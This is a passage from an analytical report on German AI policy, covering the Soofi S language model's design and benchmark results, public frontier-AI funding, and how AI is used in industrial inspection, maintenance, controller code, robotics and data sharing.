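Soofi S has 52 layers of three kinds. Six are attention layers, in which the model compares each token with all earlier ones and keeps data about all of them in memory. In a conventional language model, every layer block uses attention, and with long texts the chip spends much of its time fetching the stored data. Another 23 layers, of a type called Mamba-2, keep a running summary of fixed size instead. The remaining 23 contain the experts. A small network picks six of 128 experts for each token, and two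 more process every token, so only 3.2 billion parameters are active at a time.

This means the model needs little computing power to run. Droste and colleagues measured about 4,800 tokens a second on a single chip with texts of 40,000 tokens and 32 requests at once. That is nine times as many as for Ministral 3 14B, a smaller model from the French company Mistral. This speed would help manufacturers that want to search long technical documents on their own servers.

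The consortium took the design unchanged from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano but trained the parameters from scratch. Most of the data also come from Nvidia. Its public datasets make up about four fifths of the material for the first and longest phase of training, based on adding up the sources that Droste and colleagues list. The chips and the training software are also Nvidia's. The German contribution was to run the training in a German data centre, evaluate the model and, above all, choose the data.

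The model trained on 26.7 trillion tokens. German made up 7.2 per cent of the training data in the first phase and 15.3 per cent in the second, when the developers concentrated on their best sources. In Nvidia's training recipe, all languages other than English together account for about five per cent. Good German text is scarce, so the team licensed an archive of 193 million newspaper and trade-press articles and added machine translations of English texts.

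#### Results

Droste and colleagues compared Soofi S with 15 other open models, all before post-training. The table shows their average scores on English and German benchmarks, and their scores on competition mathematics in German and LBPP, a set of programming tasks designed to avoid questions models may have seen in training.

| Model | Origin | English | German | Maths in German | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
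| Soofi S | Germany | 77.3 | 85.3 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | China | 81.3 | 87.6 | 76.5 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | United States | 79.0 | 85.1 | 65.6 | 22.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | France | 77.8 | 84.3 | 55.1 | 27.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | United States | 76.7 | 80.7 | 58.1 | 38.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | United States | 75.8 | 74.7 | 48.5 | 32.1 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 71.1 | 79.4 | 29.0 | 6.4 |
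| EuroLLM 22B | EU project | 68.9 | 76.7 | 28.4 | 10.7 |

Soofi S has the best average scores among the models whose developers also disclose their training data and methods, such as Olmo and Apertus. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores higher in both English and German with about as many active parameters. Droste and colleagues write that Soofi S beats every "European sovereign baseline" in their comparison, but they don't count Mistral's models among these. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B is slightly ahead of Soofi S in English and one point behind it in German.

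The comparison with Nemotron is the most informative because the two models have the same design. Soofi S scored 4.6 points higher in German and 0.6 points higher in English, so the different data improved its German without harming its English overall. It scored 15.1 points higher on a test of German language proficiency. That gain could justify a national model for a company that works mainly in German, although Qwen3.5 scored even higher on the same test.

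The scores warrant some caution. The developers had deliberately included paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks in the training data. Outside users then found that the data also contained actual test questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. The consortium's software had selected them because GPQA publishes its test questions under the label "train". The developers removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages for all models. A separate evaluation with unpublished questions confirmed the results, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), but ellamind, a consortium member, ran it. Soofi S leads the models in the table on two popular programming benchmarks but falls behind Nemotron on LBPP, as one would expect if practice questions had helped a little.

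Critics also called Soofi S "overtrained" because it was trained on several hundred tokens per parameter. A well-known rule from Google DeepMind recommends about 20 for a fixed amount of compute. Michael Fromm, one of the technical leads, replied that the rule does not apply to mixtures of experts. A simpler defence is that the rule is meant to produce the best model from a given training budget and leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users can therefore sensibly train a small model for longer. A more practical weakness is the model's handling of long texts. When it had to pick out frequently occurring words from texts longer than 32,000 tokens, Soofi S found only about three per cent of the answers, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for Nemotron.

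#### Distance from the frontier

Droste and colleagues write that Soofi S reaches the "capability frontier" at a fraction of the usual running cost. They use the term to mean the best performance for a given number of active parameters, and they do not compare Soofi S with leading models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2. Many of their benchmarks, such as grade-school mathematics, would no longer distinguish the leading models from one another.

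Training compute gives a rough idea of how far Soofi S and Kolibri-1 are from the frontier. By the usual rule of thumb, training Soofi S took about 5 × 10²³ operations (6 × 3.2 billion × 26.7 trillion), and Kolibri-1 took slightly less. DeepSeek used about six times as much for V3 in 2024, and xAI used about a thousand times as much for Grok 4. Philipp Slusallek of DFKI told the broadcaster Saarländischer Rundfunk that the speed of Soofi's development shows the AI race is far from decided. It does show that a German team can train a respectable small model within months, but the team started from Nvidia's published design and data, and nobody publishes the equivalent for frontier models.

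#### Release

The consortium has published its training and evaluation code, its settings and a list of every data source. It says others could rebuild about 99 per cent of the data mix. The rest is the newspaper archive, which it is not allowed to share. Soofi described the model itself as a closed beta for selected partners and "not an open release", and promised a permissive licence for the final version. In July The Decoder expected the dialogue and reasoning versions within weeks, but on 7 September Ermisch wrote that the consortium was still preparing the general release. Aleph Alpha released Kolibri-1 less than a month later.

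A larger model, Soofi L, was already in training in July.

### Two bets on the frontier

SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is looking for new kinds of model rather than repeating what American companies have done. Its Next Frontier AI competition offers teams 125 million euros over 24 months for this work. Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI* reported that SPRIND described the aim as "leapfrogging to the next frontier" rather than entering the current race in language models. The competition and AI commission also used the word "leapfrogging" months later. Applicants could propose new architectures, training methods or systems of cooperating agents, but not incremental improvements to existing designs.

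In July 2026 SPRIND (2026) announced the ten teams that an international jury had chosen for its Next Frontier AI competition, from applicants in more than 30 countries. Three are German, and the others come from the United Kingdom, Switzerland, France and Italy. They include Aionic Labs, Weight Space Labs and Continuous Intelligence, according to SPRIND's *Ten teams selected for Stage 1 of Next Frontier AI* (2026). Each team receives up to three million euros in the first of three stages, and up to six teams advance to the second. A team that completes all three stages can receive 26.5 million euros in total. SPRIND hopes the competition will produce at least three European frontier labs. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* (2026), follow-on funding for the winners could reach a billion euros.

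If a winning team spent its entire 26.5 million on chips at two dollars an hour, it would get about 15 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 4% of Grok 4's training run, and it would leave nothing for salaries or experiments. A team could use the money to show that a new idea works on a small scale, but it would then need private investors to build a large model. Johannes Otterbach, who helped to start the competition, seems to agree. He called the 125 million a launchpad and said that Europe needs thirty well-funded bets instead of three (SPRIND). The teams began work in July 2026, so it is too early to judge them.

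The EU has chosen the more conventional route of building a very large model. On 19 June 2026 the European Commission named EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, the winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). EUROPA is to develop an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. The Commission had asked for a model that outperforms the state of the art.

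The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of supercomputers, for one year, according to Domyn (2026). A generous estimate of the network's power is 100,000 H100 chips, four times that of Jupiter in Jülich. EUROPA's full share would then equal 2,500 chips, which could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed. That is about sixty times the compute used for Soofi S and ten times that used for DeepSeek's V3, so it should be enough to train a good open model. But xAI used sixteen times as much for Grok 4, released in 2025. Without much more compute from elsewhere or an unusually efficient method, EUROPA is unlikely to outperform the leading models when it finishes.

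Jakob Uszkoreit, a German computer scientist, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. He has asked for 50 billion euros, which is 400 times SPRIND's budget but about a thirteenth of what Goldman Sachs expected the five large American technology companies to spend in 2026 alone.

### Companies that chose other contests

Europe's commercially successful AI companies have mostly avoided competing directly to build the best general model. Mistral comes closest, with large general models such as Mistral Large 3, but it publishes many of them for others to run and sells to companies and governments that want control over their AI. Investors value this position. In September 2026 Mistral raised three billion euros at a valuation of more than 21 billion, according to Marchandon. The round was 24 times the budget of SPRIND's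 competition.

DeepL, based in Cologne, focuses on machine translation. It has offered this since 2017, at first only as a free service, and trains its own specialised language models. Translation suits a smaller developer because customers can easily judge the quality, and because a company that collects corrections from professional translators has data that a general developer lacks. But general language models have become good translators without being built for it, so DeepL can't ignore advances in those models.

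Black Forest Labs in Freiburg makes the FLUX image generators. Investors valued it at 3.25 billion dollars in December 2025, less than two years after its founding. Its chief executive, Robin Rombach, had earlier worked on latent diffusion in a small German research group with Björn Ommer, later a member of the competition and AI commission. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. Latent diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image and converts the result into pixels only at the end, which takes far less computing. The method changed how the whole field works, and some of the group's members built Black Forest Labs on it. Latent diffusion is a better example than DeepSeek of what the commission meant by efficient algorithms.

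Both German companies succeeded without having to outspend OpenAI on general language models, which supports Reiche's broader idea that Germany should choose where to compete. Their success is weaker evidence that Germany can lead in industrial AI, because translation and image generation are digital products that customers anywhere can buy online and use without connecting them to machines or adapting them to a factory.

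### The forecast and the ministry's own money

If winning means owning the world's best language model, the strictest reading, there is no reason in the record to doubt Reiche. No German or European project has come close to building one, and the public projects have a small fraction of the necessary compute. SPRIND's teams could change this only if one of them finds a way to make today's scale less important.

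The minister's forecast looks too pessimistic if winning means having a competitive model that can replace an American or Chinese one. Mistral already offers such models for many purposes. Soofi S and Kolibri-1 could replace foreign models for narrower jobs, such as searching German documents on a company's own servers, but not yet for the long programming and research tasks that frontier models now handle. Aleph Alpha's commercial record is discouraging, but Mistral, DeepL and Black Forest Labs have all attracted customers and investors without leading in general language models.

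The ministry is funding a language model, Soofi S, although the minister expects Germany to lose the race in such models. In Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi kündigt Modell für industrielle KI in Europa an*, the project's technical head, Nicolas Flores-Herr, says Soofi S is meant as a technical foundation for industrial AI, not as another general chatbot. Jörg Bienert of the KI Bundesverband adds the risk of dependence. Ermisch quotes him on June 2026, when a US authority's decision cut off companies outside the United States from Claude Fable 5 overnight. Seen this way, the funding is a kind of insurance, and its 20 to 25 million euros are a modest sum, less than a single SPRIND finalist can receive.

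How useful Soofi S would be as insurance depends on how far it trails the model it would have to replace. The consortium wants to build larger and more powerful models if the project continues. That is understandable, but it would move Germany back towards the scaling race that the ministry's own advisers want it to leave.

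## How industrial AI works

Whether a manufacturer could manage with a model like Soofi S depends on the job, because some of the AI in a modern factory contains no language model. In a plant that makes 100,000 small metal parts a day, for example, cameras check every part and sensors record the vibration of the presses. Small industrial computers control the conveyors and grippers, and a robot packs the finished parts into boxes. AI can help with each of these jobs, but the models range from networks that a laptop can train in minutes to the largest LLMs.

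### Inspecting parts

A camera photographs each part under fixed lighting. Engineers often train a neural network only on pictures of good parts, a method called anomaly detection, because a well-run plant makes few defective parts and the next defect may look different from all earlier ones. The network gives each new image a score for how much it differs from the good ones, and usually produces a heatmap that marks the suspicious spot. Engineers choose a threshold, and parts that score above it leave the line.

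Models calculate the score in several ways. One type compresses the image and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on images of good parts, it rebuilds a scratch badly, and the difference between the original and the copy reveals the defect. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this type for a pharmaceutical line that moulds, fills and seals plastic containers in one process. The model was trained on 2.8 million small greyscale image patches and keeps within the 500 milliseconds the line allows for each image. Other models store numerical descriptions of patches from good images and measure how far each patch of a new image is from the closest stored one.

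These are small special-purpose models, although many build on networks that others trained on ordinary photographs. They can fail when the lighting, surface or camera changes. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026), from a project with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, tested 19 of them on pictures of reflective metal parts. The team sorted the pictures into three groups by colour and trained each model on about 300 good parts per group. Each score combines missed defects and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The model that did best in the first two groups scored 0.87 and 0.76, while another scored 0.86 and 0.17. The team's inspection software therefore leaves the decision to inspectors, who accept, reject or redraw the areas the model marks.

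### False alarms

Suppose that 100 of the plant's 100,000 daily parts, or 0.1 per cent, are defective. A detector that catches 99 per cent of defects finds 99 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 good parts, it raises 999 false alarms. Although the detector classifies 99 per cent of all parts correctly, only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9 per cent, are real.

This happens because good parts far outnumber bad ones. The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate and the share of defective parts, for a detector that catches 99 per cent of defects.

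| Defective parts | Good parts wrongly flagged | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 99 | 9,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.6% | 1% | 594 | 994 | 37% |

The 0.6 per cent in the last row is the actual share of defects among almost 1.2 million records from a Bosch production line. The figure appears in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), which also lists wasted parts, expensive stoppages and staff who stop trusting the system as consequences of false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, as in the first row, is common in research. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) also uses this rate, but describes it as suitable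 only for benchmarks or for a first screening that people then review.

A chatbot can be useful with a much higher error rate than a defect detector because a person reads its answer and can ignore it or ask again. A machine acts directly on the detector's 100,000 daily results, rejecting a part or stopping the line without anyone reading them. The one defective part a day that the detector misses may end up in a customer's brakes.

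A plant can send the flagged parts to a second check. If this check dismisses 90 per cent of the false alarms but also 5 per cent of the real ones, about 94 real and 100 false alarms remain. Nearly half the remaining alarms are real, but the plant misses five more defects a day. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites a case in which such filtering greatly improved detection on one dataset, and warns that filtering too aggressively can hide real defects.

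*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes an attempt at Siemens to reduce manual checks of circuit boards. About 99 per cent of the soldering points that an inspection machine flagged as defective were fine. The goal was a model that would save staff at least 40 per cent of the manual checks and miss no more than 1 per cent of the real defects. Two models, each made up of many decision trees, met these targets on average in testing, but they missed 5 to 15 per cent of the defects in data from later production.

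The test had used a random sample from the same period as the training data, so it couldn't show how the model would perform once production changed. Accuracy was also a poor measure, since a program that always answered "false alarm" would have been right 99 per cent of the time. Staff could notice the decline only if they kept checking boards the model had cleared, which is the work the model was meant to save them.

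### Predicting machine failure

Unplanned stops in production are expensive. *Process Integrated Computer Vision for Real-Time Failure Prediction in Steel Rolling Mill* (2025) describes a mill that used to have about 60 "cobbles" a month, in which the hot steel leaves its path and jams the line. Each one halted production for about half an hour. Engineers installed cameras to detect unusual vibration and misaligned parts, and combined the images with machine signals to keep the false-alarm rate down to 2.8 per cent.

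Many systems that detect machine faults use only vibration data. When a ball in a damaged bearing rolls over a crack, it causes a small knock, which repeats at a frequency that depends on the bearing's shape and speed. Engineers use a Fourier transform to split a recording of the vibration into its frequencies. A model then compares the pattern with those of healthy and damaged bearings.

Tokic, Djukanović and colleagues tried this at Siemens on the motor of a servo press (*TSFM in-context learning for time-series classification of bearing health status*, 2025). They recorded its vibration 48,000 times a second for about a minute and reduced each recording to 3,840 numbers, each giving the average strength of a narrow band of frequencies. The model's task was to classify the bearing as normal, damaged on the outer ring, damaged on the inner ring, or contaminated with sand.

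Their model was a foundation model for sensor data, with 750 million parameters, pre-trained on 124 billion data points from many fields. It resembles an LLM, but it continues a series of measurements instead of a text. Without training it on the press, the researchers gave it 69 labelled recordings followed by a new, unlabelled one, and the model predicted the missing label. It was right 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 97.9 per cent for a conventional neural network with about a million parameters that they trained for this task alone.

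The foundation model was therefore no more accurate, but it needed only 69 labelled recordings, while the small network trained on almost 200. Needing fewer recordings is useful because machines rarely break, and few companies want to damage a press to collect examples. *Data-Efficient Motor Condition Monitoring with Time Series Foundation Models* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 per cent accuracy on motor faults with 1 per cent of the training data.

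#### Machines the model has never seen

A plant also needs to know whether a model will work on the next machine, for which it has no examples. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, tested this on 24 public datasets covering bearings, batteries, wind turbines and other equipment. They gave LLM agents the data from some machines and two hours to build a program that detects faults or estimates wear and remaining life. Then they ran each program on machines the agent hadn't seen. They compared its error, E, with the average error of two simple models, B:

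score = 100 × (1 − E / B), or zero if the result is negative

A program scores 50 if it halves the error. The researchers ran the same test on sensor foundation models and on AutoML, software that automatically tries out standard models.

| Approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (agent) | 43.0 |
| Kimi K3 (agent) | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (agent) | 36.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna (agent) | 30.8 |
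| AutoML with standard signal features | 18.7 |
| Gemma 4 (agent, runs on local hardware) | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.6 (agent, runs on local hardware) | 14.3 |
| Two sensor foundation models, further trained on each task | 12.5 and 11.2 |

The LLMs did well here because they worked as engineers, testing designs on each machine's data and delivering a finished program that then ran without the LLM. The programs were mostly conventional. Only 6 of Astra's 58 original designs used a neural network, and when the researchers had Astra simplify its designs and remove the neural networks, the average score hardly changed. Access to the data mattered far more. When Astra had to plan its designs from a description of the machine, without seeing any measurements, its score fell from 44.2 to 29.5.

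The sensor foundation models did well on some bearings but scored below 2 on ten or more of the datasets. They might have done better if they had been tuned to each machine instead of run with one fixed set-up. Published specialist methods often disappointed too. In the researchers' reconstruction, three methods with reported accuracies above 99 per cent on one bearing dataset reached only 58 to 67 per cent when tested on bearings that were not in the training data.

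Agents aren't dependable enough to work unchecked. Nearly one in ten of Astra's programs did worse than the simple models. Qwen3.6, which can run on a single workstation, failed to produce a working program in 17 of 58 attempts, usually because it ran out of time.

#### LLMs that read the sensor data themselves

LLMs are much weaker when they have to interpret measurements directly. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested six of them on recordings from industrial robots, with questions about what the robot was doing, what would happen after a collision, or what had gone wrong. On a sample of questions about the robot's current state, a human expert scored 96 per cent and the best model 71. In fault diagnosis, GPT-5.1 labelled only 14 per cent of the normal runs as normal, so as a monitor in the example plant it would flag most of the healthy machines.

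Giving GPT-5.1 tools did not raise its average score. It gained about 20 percentage points on some questions by doing calculations in code, but lost about 10 on others, mainly because it copied a forecasting program's estimates. In *PHMForge* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 and ready-made maintenance algorithms solved 80.8 per cent of 99 maintenance scenarios, below the roughly 85 per cent that industrial studies typically require before a system may work unsupervised. Both tests used models older than today's best, so the gap has probably narrowed.

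### Writing controller code and searching documents

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small, robust computers that run conveyors, grippers and other machines. Many times a second, a PLC reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the motors and valves. Engineers can now describe in plain language what a machine should do and have an LLM write the program.

Such a program can look correct and still fail in the plant. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that has to lift a part. The LLM's program closes the gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes a little more slowly than usual, the lift goes up without the part. A better program waits until a sensor confirms the grip.

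Kim and his co-authors had six LLMs write programs for 100 tasks and ran them in a simulated plant, varying conditions such as the speed of the equipment. GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of the easy cases but only 25 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. In the hard tasks that involved moving machinery into position, 65 per cent of its runs broke a safety rule, for example by moving the machinery when movement was forbidden.

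Automatic checks did not help consistently. In one case, the AI system wrote both the program and the rules for checking it, and made the same mistake in both. Each required the receiving device to confirm that it had the part before the gripper let go. The device could only confirm this afterwards, so the gripper never opened.

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight LLMs write programs for 301 mostly short tasks and compared their outputs with those of reference programs after every cycle. Some 84 per cent of the programs compiled, meaning that the computer could translate them into a form it can run, but only 72 per cent behaved correctly throughout. Checking only the final output would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs in one part of the study, because many errors appeared for a few cycles and then vanished. When the researchers generated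 several versions of each program, repaired them and tested them against each other, the success rate rose from 75 to 83 per cent.

GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and in the main *PLCWorld* test it had only one attempt, without feedback from the simulator. A current agent that can run the simulation and correct its own program would probably do better. Engineers would still have to test the program carefully before using it to control heavy machinery.

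Searching technical documents is easier for an LLM. Software divides manuals and maintenance reports into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns a technician's question into numbers, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the LLM, which writes an answer. The technician can check the answer against the passages. The method fails if the search picks the manual for a similar machine, or if nobody wrote the answer down.

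Much of a factory's knowledge is in the heads of experienced workers. Bosch is testing AI with Microsoft at its Feuerbach plant to preserve this knowledge before workers leave, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Künstliche Intelligenz bei Bosch* (2026). A smaller model such as Soofi S could be good enough for many searches of such knowledge. Its weakness with long texts matters less when the software gives it only a few short passages.

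### Robots that follow instructions

A conventional industrial robot repeats the movements an engineer has programmed, so each part has to arrive in the right position. A vision-language-action model can adjust the robot's movements using camera images. It takes an image, the position of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the bag in the box", and produces a short series of movements. The robot carries them out, and the model then generates the next ones from a new image. Developers usually start with a model that already connects images with language and train it on recordings of people steering the robot through a task.

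The language part can be small because the instructions are short. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a model that runs on a single graphics card, using less than one gigabyte of its memory. The model completed 97.6 per cent of 2,000 trials in a standard set of simulated tasks. Such models have more trouble controlling real robots. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), several models controlling a cheap robot arm succeeded in 70 to 95 per cent of attempts to move a pen, but in no more than 10 per cent of attempts to sort objects by colour.

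Factories are trying vision-language-action (VLA) models on jobs that are hard to program by hand. The robot in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) places an accessory bag in the space left inside a package, which is difficult because the bag changes shape. The team had to refine the hardware, software and the way it collected training data.

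BMW tested a humanoid robot at its American plant in Spartanburg for ten months. The robot worked for about 1,250 hours and positioned more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal for welding, according to Interia's *BMW pokazało nowych pracowników. Nie biorą urlopu i nie chodzą na przerwy*. At that pace, about 72 pieces an hour, a robot with TurboVLA's success rate in simulation of 97.6 per cent would fail about 17 times in a ten-hour shift, and each time somebody might have to clear the line. BMW has since chosen Leipzig for its first European pilot, with the technology company Hexagon. It wants to try the robots in battery and component production, according to Evertiq's *BMW to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany* (2026).

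### Digital twins and world models

Testing new movements on a running production line is expensive and can be dangerous, so engineers prefer to simulate them first. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular machine, line or factory. Engineers can use one to find out, for example, whether a faster conveyor would overload the next station. Volkswagen and Siemens have tested twins of production lines, according to DW's *Germany's industrial titans embrace the AI age* (2025).

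A digital twin based only on design drawings becomes less accurate as the real machine wears. Siemens and the software company IFS therefore plan to combine design data with maintenance and operating records, ap Verlag reported. The twin can then show how the machine performs now, and staff can use this to plan maintenance.

Every simulation of this kind needs a rule for calculating what happens next:

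next state = F(current state, action)

In a conventional digital twin, engineers write F using geometry and the laws of physics. A world model is a neural network that learns F from data, often from video. Engineers know what their equations leave out, but they have to build a twin for each production line and can hardly describe every way a cable might bend. A world model can also cover flexible objects such as cables and bags, but nobody can look up why it made a particular prediction.

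*FLUX 3 x mimic* describes how Black Forest Labs, the maker of the FLUX image generators, turned its newest model into a world model for robots. The company trained the model on tens of millions of hours of general video and hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling things. Predicting how a video continues took up over 95 per cent of the training cost. The company argues that the model has to learn how objects move, what they weigh and what happens when they touch, or the predicted video will look wrong.

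A small second network reads the video model's internal calculations and turns them into movements. The video model has already learned physics during its expensive training, so the robot should need fewer demonstrations of each new task. The complete system reacts in 101 milliseconds. Black Forest Labs and its partner, the robot maker mimic, have tested it at Audi, whose engineers have long found it difficult to automate work with soft parts. Audi's Christoph Schneider said the robots did handling work that would have been impossible with conventional robotics.

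These are the companies' own results, and their published comparison with other models used 20 trials per task. A robot that fails one time in ten has a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 trials without a mistake, so 20 trials are too few to establish whether a robot is reliable enough for a production line.

At the German government's digital summit, Bosch's digital chief, Tanja Rückert, called world models an opportunity for Europe. According to Krone, she wants to train them on real data from factories and vehicles, which is not available on the internet. Whether this data gives German companies an advantage depends partly on who owns it. Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs told the same audience that visual world models learn intuitive physics and can run on the device itself. A robot that doesn't depend on the cloud can keep working when the connection fails.

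A model can learn only so much from observation. Ishansh Gupta, who leads AI and digitalisation at BMW, said in DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026) that industrial AI will mature only once models deliver causal insights. Recordings of a press may show that high temperatures and cracked parts occur together, but not whether cooling the press would prevent the cracks. Recordings that include a robot's actions are more useful because they show what each action led to. World models for whole factories would need similar records of what happened when engineers changed a setting.

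### Which uses need a strong language model

The answer depends partly on whether one means running a system or building it.

| Use | What runs in the factory | Need for a strong LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Small special-purpose model | None for running it |
| Failure prediction | Small special-purpose model or sensor foundation model | None for running it, but a great help in building it |
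| Controller code | Ordinary program without AI | High while writing and correcting the code |
| Document search | LLM with a search system | A smaller LLM may be enough |
| Robots with instructions | Vision-language-action or video-action model | Low for short, simple instructions |

Antonio Krüger, who heads the German research centre DFKI, told DW that industrial AI lets Germany design smaller, specialised models using data from the Mittelstand. The table largely supports this for models that run beside the machines. These models are cheap to train, and a German company can own them completely.

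In Chen, Zeng and Barros's test, very large models were the best at building small ones. The agents small enough to run on a plant's own hardware scored barely half as much as the weakest of the four large agents. Giving Qwen3.6 Astra's designs didn't help, because it couldn't carry out the more complicated plans in the time available and so delivered working programs less often. A company that keeps its data inside the plant for secrecy may therefore be unable to use the best agents for building its models.

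A factory that lost access to its LLM could keep using its finished inspection and prediction programs. But products, suppliers and machines change, and a model can start missing defects soon after it passes its tests, as the Siemens circuit boards showed. The factory would have to rebuild its models regularly, and this would take its engineers longer without a strong LLM.

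## Whether Germany's industrial data is an advantage

Engineers need recent data from the relevant machines to rebuild a defect detector or a failure-prediction model. Reiche was optimistic mainly because German companies have a lot of this data. Whether it gives Germany a lead depends on what the companies can do with it and what data their competitors have.

### The argument for an advantage

LLM developers took much of their training text from the public internet, where their competitors could collect it too, but the pressure readings of a German forging press are not available there. To get comparable data, a newcomer has to buy a press, make parts on it for years and record what happens, including rare failures. In the example plant, which makes 100,000 parts a day, a defect that affects one part in a million turns up about every ten days, so collecting 30 examples would take about 300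 days regardless of how much computing power the newcomer has.

According to Krone, Tanja Rückert of Bosch called industrial data a decisive competitive advantage for safe and reliable industrial AI. Geburtig writes in the ZDF article *KI in der deutschen Industrie* that German companies have collected machine, process and sensor data for decades and employ the engineers and skilled workers who understand it. German factories have 449 robots per 10,000 employees, the third-highest density in the world.

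In recommendation 10, the competition and AI commission named industrial domain knowledge as Europe's decisive advantage. It advised the government to support open, high-quality data spaces in which companies can pool this knowledge. The distinction between knowledge and data matters because anyone with access can copy a file of measurements in seconds, but not a toolmaker's sense of why a spindle has started to hum. Reiche was already making a version of her August claim in April, in a statement that Podszun and colleagues printed next to the recommendation. She said Germany could become the world's pacesetter in industrial AI if it acts decisively.

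The argument holds only if companies can use the data they own, and can combine it with other companies' data when they have too little. Foreign competitors must also have neither equally good data nor an easy way to do without it.

### From sensor readings to training data

A row of raw machine data might contain a time, a memory address such as DB12.DBD4 and the number 73.2. The engineer who set up the machine knows that this is the temperature of the lower die in degrees Celsius. A colleague in another department can't tell, and a neighboring machine may use the same address for oil pressure.

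Most models also need labels, in this case whether each part turned out well. That information is usually in the quality department's database, and software has to match it to the machine's readings by time. If the example plant runs around the clock, it makes a part every 0.86 seconds. If the clocks on the press and the inspection camera differ by five seconds, the software attaches every result to a part about six places away, and the model is trained on mismatched labels. The model also needs context, because a rise in pressing force may mean that the tool is worn, or only that the latest delivery of steel is harder.

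Old archives of industrial data are often less useful than their size suggests. In a Siemens experiment with a servo press, a sensor recorded vibration 48,000 times a second, which would produce about eight gigabytes a day at two bytes per reading. A company that kept only averages to save space has lost the record of the small knocks that reveal a damaged bearing.

Rainer Stark, a professor of industrial information technology at the Technical University of Berlin, thinks the problem is largely organisational. He told ap Verlag that German industry has large datasets but keeps them in "Datenkellern" (data cellars), separate databases and servers that are hard to open up. Departments rarely discuss using their data together, and the IT staff don't know what the data from production or development mean. When asked to name a successful AI made in Germany, Stark could think of in-house systems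 but none that is generally available.

Surveys support Stark's account. Bitkom (2026) asked 604 German companies with at least 20 employees how far they use the potential of their data. Five per cent said fully, 32 per cent to a fairly large extent, 48 per cent rather little and 13 per cent not at all. The share making little or no use had not improved since 2025, when it was 60 per cent. Of the companies in this group, 29 per cent were trying to change that.

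Those samples include shops and service companies, so a survey of manufacturers alone is more relevant to Reiche's claim. Its results are no better. Between early February and mid-March 2026, Bitkom interviewed 555 manufacturers with at least 100 employees about digital twins. According to Dr. Web's *Die deutsche Industrie verschläft den digitalen Zwilling* (2026), 57 per cent said they lack the necessary data and 48 per cent saw shortcomings in their own IT. Only 23 per cent counted themselves among the leaders or pioneers. Many of these companies probably have sensors on their machines, but a digital twin cannot use readings that nobody can find or interpret.

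Podszun and colleagues cite a 2022 European Commission estimate that 80 per cent of industrial data go unused. Much of that data may not be worth using, since a sensor that records the same normal temperature every second for ten years adds little information after the first few weeks.

### How data spaces work

Stark also complains that many Mittelstand companies try to train AI alone, although larger models need input from many sources. He wants them to work with supposed competitors too, and points out that they needn't share data from their newest and most important project. If the example plant pooled its images with nine others that use the same process, they would have 30 examples of the rare defect after one month instead of ten months.

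A data space lets companies exchange data without copying everything into one central store. Catena-X, which serves the car industry, is the best-known German example. Suppose that a supplier discovers a bad batch of steel in its brake parts and the carmaker wants to know which cars contain them:

1. The supplier keeps its production records on its own computers. It lists them in a catalogue, with a description in a standard format and conditions such as "only for tracing defects".
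2. The carmaker finds the entry and sends a request through its connector, a program that links its computers to the data space.
3. The supplier's connector checks who is asking and whether the carmaker accepts the conditions.
4. If so, the records go directly from the supplier to the carmaker, which compares the part numbers with its own and recalls only the affected cars.

The standard format saves the most work. Without it, each supplier has to build a new connection for every customer, and each customer may have a different name for the same part. The connectors also enforce the data owner's access rules, as Podszun and colleagues explain. But once the carmaker has a copy of the data, the supplier relies mostly on the contract to prevent misuse.

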